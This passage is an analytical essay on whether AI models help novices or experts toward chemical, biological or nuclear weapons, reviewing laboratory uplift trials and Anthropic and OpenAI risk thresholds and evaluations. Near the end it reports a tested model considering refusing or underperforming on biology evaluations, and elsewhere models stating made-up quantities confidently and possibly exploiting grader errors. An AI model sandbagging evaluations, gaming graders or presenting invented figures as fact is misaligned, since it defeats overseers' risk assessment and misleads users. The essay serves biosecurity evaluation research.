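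The exact size of the effect is uncertain. All the answers to the short questions came from the same ten people, so one person who was particularly good with models could have noticeably affected the results. Some participants also found questions from two public tests posted in full online. The researchers stopped using one of these tests early and asked people not to look at the answers to the other. But these problems seem unlikely to explain all of the fivefold difference on the virology test.

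The models often scored higher alone than beginners did using them. On the molecular biology test, for example, the models scored 49.2%, almost twice as high as the people using them. The models could give good answers, but the beginners did not always get those answers out of them or believe them. Most beginners said they tried to verify what the models told them, and about half said they were unsure when different models disagreed. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which suggests that some of the checking made their answers worse. On one very hard set of general questions, however, beginners with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%.

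### Why the laboratory result is different

Both studies used models from about the same period, so better models can't explain the larger effect on computer tasks. The main difference is what participants have to do with an answer. At a computer, they can submit what the model wrote, and Zhang and colleagues found signs that many did. Laboratory participants still have to recognise the right bottle, hold the pipette correctly and notice when the cells look unhealthy.

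Experts also wrote the computer-based questions, while beginners in a laboratory had to work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues suggest that the beginners may not have known enough to spot a wrong answer or think of a good follow-up question. About 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph, though a picture might have shown the model what they couldn't describe. But people who uploaded more photographs or exchanged more text with the models were not noticeably more likely to succeed at growing cells.

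Measuring only whether people finish a long procedure can also miss real help from a model. Suppose casting a halvite bell has five stages, and a beginner with the internet has a 60% chance of getting through each one. The chance of finishing is 0.6^5, or about 7.8%. A model might raise the chance to 75% for four of the stages but lower it to 25% for the fifth by giving bad advice. The chance of finishing is then 0.75^4 × 0.25, or about 7.9%, which is almost the same as with the internet alone.

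The internet was also a stronger alternative to models in the laboratory. The tasks were standard, with plenty of published instructions and demonstrations. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how to hold a flask, which is hard to explain in text. Between the second week and the last, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping. Over the same period, the group without models grew more convinced that having them would have helped.

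The Long-Form Virology test may be another example of good documents removing the advantage of having a model. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper the task was based on, and people with models did no better than people without. They think providing the paper turned the task from finding information into reading it. The evidence is weak, though, because they accidentally left out part of the instructions to the human participants, and some models refused to answer.

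### Wrong advice about a choice on paper

Some commentators took Active Site's result as proof that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, because the models could supply beginners with the biology but not the manual skill to apply it. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND tested this explanation by reviewing the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

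They concentrated on the DNA assembly task, where the model group did slightly worse than the internet group. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. They could do this on a computer, so a model should have been able to help.

According to the original records, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials, and 56 of those requests included the correct pieces. Only 12 people went on to make the correct product, so it looked as if the other 44 who had requested the correct pieces knew what to do but lacked the skill to do it.

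The notebooks showed that many people had requested several pieces, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces, and another 4 used the right pieces with the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the manual part was therefore 41%, rather than the 21% that the original records implied.

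We can use this to estimate how much the wrong choices might have lowered the success rate. If all 60 had started with a correct plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people with models (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that the others might have failed for some other reason. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed, so practical skill remained a serious obstacle.

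Their analysis covers only people who had models, so it doesn't show whether the internet group made the same wrong choices less often. But it does show that frequent bad advice was part of why models failed to help. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. As a result, although people with models made their first requests sooner than the internet group, they were no more likely to request the right things.

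The reason beginners fail affects predictions about later models. If they fail because nobody can explain in words how to handle cells, a better language model may not help much. But if they fail because the model picks the wrong item from a list, a better model could fix the problem even if the beginners got no better at handling cells.

### Newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. They think a future trial could therefore find more uplift. This inference is reasonable, but they based it on checking the models' advice rather than watching beginners follow it. They describe uplift studies with more advanced models as future work.

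After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected only a small change if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models. Parry and colleagues report a median forecast that 7% of people with models would finish the core tasks in a 2026 trial, and 11% in a 2030 trial. The forecasters did not have the transcript analysis, which gives a specific reason to expect more improvement. They may also have overcorrected, because they had just seen that their earlier forecasts were much too high.

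Trials like this take so long that their results are always somewhat out of date. A researcher who co-wrote the Active Site study says in a piece for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that the study took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. AI companies launched four new leading models while it was running. He suggests running such a trial about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers can run on every model.

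He also points out that nobody knows whether these trials overestimate or underestimate what happens outside them. Real users might have months to learn how to use a model well, and other companies might build tools that make it more useful. But Active Site's participants had advantages a beginner working alone would lack, including a fully equipped laboratory and a supply of materials.

### Help with documented tasks

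Uplift trials provide little evidence about whether a model can infer something nobody has published, because the tasks are well documented. Five people in Active Site's internet group completed the core tasks without a model, so the necessary information was available to them. A model that teaches someone to grow cells could matter a great deal for safety, even though biologists have described how to do it many times.

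The choice of DNA pieces is a partial exception. The correct combination could be derived from the sequences participants were given and known rules about how DNA joins, even if no document described this particular set of pieces. Mid-2025 models often failed to derive it, at least when beginners asked the questions.

An uplift trial could measure inference more directly if it included an unpublished step that the organisers knew. Suppose the foundry has discovered, but never published, that halvite bells crack unless the mould is warm. The organisers could ask beginners to cast a bell and record how many warmed the mould. If people with a model warmed it much more often than people with the internet, the model would probably have supplied an idea that no document about halvite contains. The organisers would first have to check that warming the mould isn't standard advice for bronze.

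Experts may be better placed than beginners to use an unpublished idea. The METR post notes that Active Site tested only whether beginners could carry out established procedures, and calls for studies of whether models help teams of experts with new designs. Such studies would be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and there is no agreed procedure for scoring a new design. They would also need much stricter oversight, since a successful team might produce something dangerous.

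## Do developers judge that models add new weapons knowledge?

Before releasing a new model, the largest AI companies assess whether it could help someone make a weapon, and they publish their findings in a system card. By early October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were treating their strongest models as able to help people make known biological or chemical weapons. Neither company had placed a model above its threshold for help with novel weapons, although Anthropic thought one of its models was close to that threshold.

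### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 defines two chemical and biological (CB) thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon of a kind that already exists. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new kinds. A well-funded team with such a model could manage the whole project without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

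OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the levels High and Critical. A model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "create known biological or chemical threats". "Counterfactual" here means beyond what they could do with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, so a model could be High even if it adds nothing to what people can already get from other models. A model is Critical if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish with no human help. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release and for a Critical model during development.

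In these definitions, "known" and "novel" describe the weapon, not the information. If the museum's halvite bell were a weapon, a model that worked out the metal's density would be helping with a known weapon, even though the foundry never published the density and the model was never taught it. CB-1 and High therefore cover stated facts, scattered facts and whatever a novice has to derive to copy an existing weapon, so a company can place a model at either level without claiming that the model inferred anything.

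CB-2 and Critical also cover unmade connections and derivations for designs that nobody has built. Because nobody has tested such designs, they usually also depend on unmeasured facts. Anthropic includes "verification and validation" in the work a CB-2 team would have to complete. A model could help with that by choosing experiments and interpreting the results, so even CB-2 doesn't require the model to infer everything from text.

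The two companies also set different thresholds for novel weapons. Anthropic's is met when a model can replace an expert, and OpenAI's when it can enable one. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably help expert teams develop a novel biological weapon faster and with a better chance of success, but can't replace most world-class experts, which puts it below Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. Whether it would also be below OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on how much help counts as enabling an expert, which OpenAI doesn't specify.

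OpenAI has become more concerned about novel weapons since it wrote these definitions. In June 2025 it expected its next models to reach High, but Dataconomy's *OpenAI fears its next AI could help build bioweapons* (2025) reported that the company was not worried about models producing entirely new weapons. By September 2026 OpenAI was using four tests for that possibility.

### How Anthropic judged Mythos 5

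Anthropic released its June 2026 model in two versions. Fable 5 is open to the public and has classifiers that restrict advanced biology, while Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards and is available only to selected partners. Anthropic ran most of the tests with human experts on an earlier version, after removing its safeguards against harmful answers.

Experts from inside and outside the company red-teamed the model by trying to get its help with each stage of developing a weapon. They scored how much it helped and how feasible its plans were. Two biologists rated it as comparable to or better than a knowledgeable specialist. Several reviewers said it gave design help that "few people could provide on demand", though within published knowledge.

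The chemists also rated the model's help at or near specialist level in a few areas. But without specialised prompting, it struggled to suggest anything beyond the published literature on threats. It gave derived quantities with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, interpolated them or made them up. The chemists could tell which only by deriving the numbers again, so a user without that skill can't know which numbers to trust. For users who have it, the model mostly saves time.

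Anthropic also ran two trials in which people planned attacks on paper. In the chemical trial, seven chemists with PhDs had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but three people are too few for a reliable comparison. In the biological trial, five teams of three used the model. Every team chose the same broad class of agent, and every plan had critical gaps. The model may have led all five teams to the same familiar choice, or that choice may have been the best available.

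### Generalists against specialists

Anthropic got its strongest evidence of CB-2 capabilities from an exercise with a beneficial goal. It formed six teams, each with a PhD-level biologist and an expert in using language models, and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on three teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. Outside experts graded the plans, and two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams.

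We can calculate how much this result should change our minds. If specialist knowledge gives no advantage once everyone has the model, every ranking of the six teams is equally likely. The chance that generalists take the top two places is then

3/6 × 2/5 = 20%

Now suppose specialists keep an advantage and would beat a generalist three times in four. We can represent this by giving each specialist team three tickets in a draw for first place and each generalist team one, then drawing again for second place from the remaining tickets. The chance that generalists take both places is

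3/12 × 2/11 ≈ 4.5%

The likelihood ratio is 20 ÷ 4.5, or about 4.4, which is a little over two bits of evidence that the specialists' advantage had disappeared. That is useful evidence, but not enough to persuade someone who started out very doubtful.

A bigger problem is that no team worked without the model, so the exercise can't show that the model removed the specialists' advantage. They may never have had much of one at this task. The graders estimated that the teams would have needed 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, but there was no comparison team to check this against. Nobody tested the plans on real plants either.

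### Predictions about unpublished sequences

Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied two tests based on unpublished data, so Mythos 5 could not have memorised the answers. In the first, the model received RNA sequences with scores from an unexplained experiment, then had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score well. Dyno had given the same problem to 57 people since 2018, most of them skilled in both biology and machine learning. On average, the model beat the 90th percentile of these people at prediction and the 75th at design. But it learned from measurements supplied during the test, so its success doesn't show what it could have inferred from text alone.

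The second test is closer to that question. The model had to estimate the probability that each of 1,000 altered versions of the shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would still assemble correctly. In one condition, it received no measurements and no specialised protein model. The score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen working shell above a randomly chosen broken one, so guessing gives 50%. Mythos 5 had the highest median score of the models Anthropic tested and beat a simple use of ESM-2, a protein language model.

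Published biology therefore contains at least some evidence about shells whose measurements nobody had published. This makes the distinction between a derivable result and an unmeasured fact less sharp, since a model may be able to predict which of two untested shells is more likely to work without being able to determine whether either does. Anthropic has no human scores for this test, so we can't tell whether a virologist would have done as well. Anthropic considers the test an early indicator of the ability to predict the properties of new virus shells, but says that passing it is not enough to show that ability.

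### Why Anthropic decided against CB-2

Anthropic's specialists write up their findings, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. One of the two main reasons the company gave for placing Mythos 5 below CB-2 was the model's poor judgement. It tended to extend whatever plan the user gave it, sometimes after noticing a flaw, and it overlooked how errors build up over many steps.

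The other reason was a lack of original ideas. Anthropic wrote that the model "reliably recombined and extended published knowledge" but rarely suggested anything reviewers considered novel. When it did go beyond the literature, people needed expertise to separate its promising ideas from speculation.

Anthropic's finding is compatible with Mythos 5 inferring many scattered facts rather than only repeating what it had read. Working out the density of halvite is recombination too, as was Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, and a reviewer might not call either result novel in the sense that CB-2 requires. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the helpful answers were already in print.

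Anthropic said the decision was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas and, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These statements are consistent with placing the model below CB-2, because a team that already has good scientists can benefit greatly from faster work and a wide knowledge of the literature, even if the model contributes no new science.

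Anthropic's later findings were similar. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and in September it concluded the same about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". It judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gives limited help to people who otherwise couldn't make such weapons.

### GPT-6 Astra and unpublished experiments

OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology and chemistry because the model passed three of the company's four thresholds for practical know-how when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. To decide whether the model was Critical, OpenAI asked it to predict experimental results. Three of the four prediction tests used unpublished data, including the one on the human protein SHP2 described earlier.

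| What the model had to predict | Astra | Astra-class model without refusals | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells assemble | 0.528 | not reported | 0.600 |
| How changes to SHP2 affect its activity | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| How certain viruses and host proteins interact | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations will appear as viruses and bacterial DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

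The first score measures how well the model put the shells in order, where 1 is a perfect ranking. ESM-2 got 0.288, so Astra did much better than this simple alternative. In the last test, the model assigned a probability to every possible mutation, and OpenAI then looked at the probabilities of those that appeared. If p is the probability given to one of them, the penalty is

−ln(p)

A penalty of 9.40 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 12,000, and a penalty of 13.13 to about 1 in 500,000. If the reported score is an average over mutations, Astra typically assigned the real mutations about a fortieth of the probability that OpenAI's threshold requires.

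OpenAI also reports scores on three of these tests for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Astra scored higher than Sol on SHP2 (0.40 against 0.30) but about the same on the virus shells (0.528 against 0.529) and the interactions (0.42 against 0.43), even though it is OpenAI's most capable broadly released model and had solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier. We would expect this pattern if missing measurements limited both models more than weak reasoning did. But this is only one comparison between two models, and a model that is excellent at mathematics may still reason poorly about proteins.

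None of the four scores passed its threshold, so OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat Astra as Critical. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary, and based most of them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Nobody knows whether a ranking score of 0.6 would make a dangerous project feasible, or whether 0.5 would be enough. The tests also don't measure whether the model can come up with creative ideas, which OpenAI lists among the main obstacles to a novel threat. All four give the model a well-defined question and ask for a prediction.

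A test that OpenAI has retired shows how hard it is to grade something new. Models designed DNA sequences to bind strongly to certain proteins, and other software estimated how well they would bind. Astra beat a freely available design program 11% of the time, far below OpenAI's threshold of 90%. But the software's estimates can be wrong, and a model could raise its score by learning to exploit those errors. OpenAI retired the test partly because it wants to base more grading on laboratory measurements.

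SecureBio, the non-profit behind the virology test, also examined Astra before its release. In one test, models had to rebuild specialised biological AI systems from the papers describing them. Across six tasks, an Astra version without refusal training reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can derive much of what it needs for this work, because the paper describes the method and the model has to do the engineering. If the result holds for other systems, a developer that publishes a detailed paper but withholds the trained model may gain less protection than it expects.

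### The unpublished nuclear tests

Almost nothing comparable is public about nuclear weapons. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological threats as a research category, which means it studies them but has not set High and Critical thresholds for them. It says its response to a worrying result would have to account "for the complexity of classified information handling". The Mythos 5 system card, which is over 300 pages long, has no section on nuclear knowledge.

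The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear weapons stockpile, has tested Anthropic's models. Anthropic said in system cards from 2025 that it doesn't publish the results, and that the agency gives it only high-level metrics and guidance. The public therefore doesn't know what the testers asked, how they graded the answers or how well any model did. The agency also helped Anthropic build the classifier that Khlaaf criticised.

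This secrecy is justified because marking an answer as correct would confirm a secret, a problem Bradbury recognised in the 1940s. Even a list of wrong answers would help a reader rule out possibilities, so the developer's own staff can't see detailed results either.

The lack of published results is also almost no evidence either way. If the agency would withhold the results whether or not a model had reconstructed something classified, their absence is equally likely in both cases. Anthropic's decision to build a classifier is slightly stronger evidence, but a cautious company might build one even if the tests had found nothing. Outsiders have the least evidence about what models can infer in nuclear weapons, the field with the best historical examples of people inferring secrets from public sources.

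### Questions the expert had not thought to ask

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has tested a chatbot for weapons risks, said that it answered questions he had not thought to ask. AI companies reply that such outputs reflect information that is already public.

An expert can be right that he had never thought of a model's answer even if the developer is also right that it was already in print. If a bell founder asks a model about moulds, for example, the answer might include something that potters have known for years. Even an expert has read only a small part of the literature outside his speciality, so his surprise is better evidence that the model is useful than that its answer was new.

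The companies' reply is weaker if they mean that public information can't add to the danger. Judge Warren rejected a similar argument in the *Progressive* case because he thought assembling information took expertise and could save another country time. A model that supplies a relevant fact when it's needed, without being asked for it, does some of that assembly, even if the fact is on a public web page. For someone who would never have searched for the fact, this may have nearly the same practical effect as a new discovery.

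To find out whether an answer was new, researchers would have to search the literature for each of its claims, check whether any they can't find follow from published work, and ask a laboratory to test those that don't. Neither Relman nor the companies could publish a list of claims about a dangerous subject, so outsiders have to rely on summaries. An expert red-teamer who ends up with an impressive plan may also have supplied part of it. In Anthropic's tests, the model's laboratory instructions stayed superficial until an expert refined them.

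### Precaution at one threshold, proof at the other

A finding of CB-1 or High is weak evidence that a model can help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic said in its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 that it could not rule out that the model gave such help, so it applied stronger safeguards. A few weeks later Active Site began its laboratory trial, which found no clear advantage for beginners who used the leading models of that summer. The trial doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, because being unable to rule out help is a much weaker claim than saying that the model helps.

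Anthropic now says it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. OpenAI likewise calls its High classification of Astra precautionary. These policies make sense for deciding on safeguards, since wrongly restricting a model usually does less harm than wrongly releasing one. But citing the classifications as scientific findings overstates what the companies have shown.

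At the higher threshold, developers come closer to requiring proof that a model has the ability. OpenAI kept Astra below Critical because its test scores were too low, and Anthropic kept Mythos 5 below CB-2 because reviewers found weaknesses. Both companies might therefore miss an ability that their tests failed to bring out. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound, since better prompting or longer runs could reveal more. Anthropic noticed that the version of Mythos 5 it tested considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of biology tasks, although the company thinks this did not affect its conclusions.

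### Few outside checks

Each company writes its own thresholds, chooses most of the tests and decides what the results mean. It also has a commercial interest in the answer. In 2025 OpenAI committed to halting development of a model that reached its Critical threshold until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Such a rule attaches a consequence to reaching the threshold, but it also gives a company a reason to prefer a result just below it.

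*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent LessWrong post assessing one of these decisions, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but objects to how Anthropic reached that conclusion. The decision depended mostly on the opinions of experts, possibly fewer than ten. Only three of them assessed help with chemical weapons, so one who is unusually easy or hard to impress would change the overall assessment.

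The reviewers also suspect that Anthropic underestimated the model on the RNA test. They calculate that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, measured by the cost of the participants' time and the model's computation. A larger budget might have raised the model's score. They suggest that Anthropic show how the score changes with the budget, which would at least show whether the score was still rising when the test stopped.

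The reviewers' most serious complaint is that Anthropic reported no outside assessment of the chemical and biological evidence for Mythos 5.1, although it had let outsiders test a similar version for other risks. Paying outside experts to red-team a model, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5, doesn't fully solve this, because the company still decides what to conclude from their findings. The reviewers want an independent party to see the unpublished evidence, ask questions and publish a conclusion. SecureBio has already done this for one of Anthropic's Risk Reports, the company's periodic assessments of all its models.

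Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers external review of Risk Reports. But Anthropic doesn't publish a new Risk Report with every model, so people can be using a model before any outsider has reviewed the judgement that it is safe to release. An outside reviewer could say whether the evidence supports that judgement without revealing any hazardous answers. However, Anthropic did not build and test the biological designs that Mythos 5 produced, so neither the company nor the reviewer would know the right answer for a new design.
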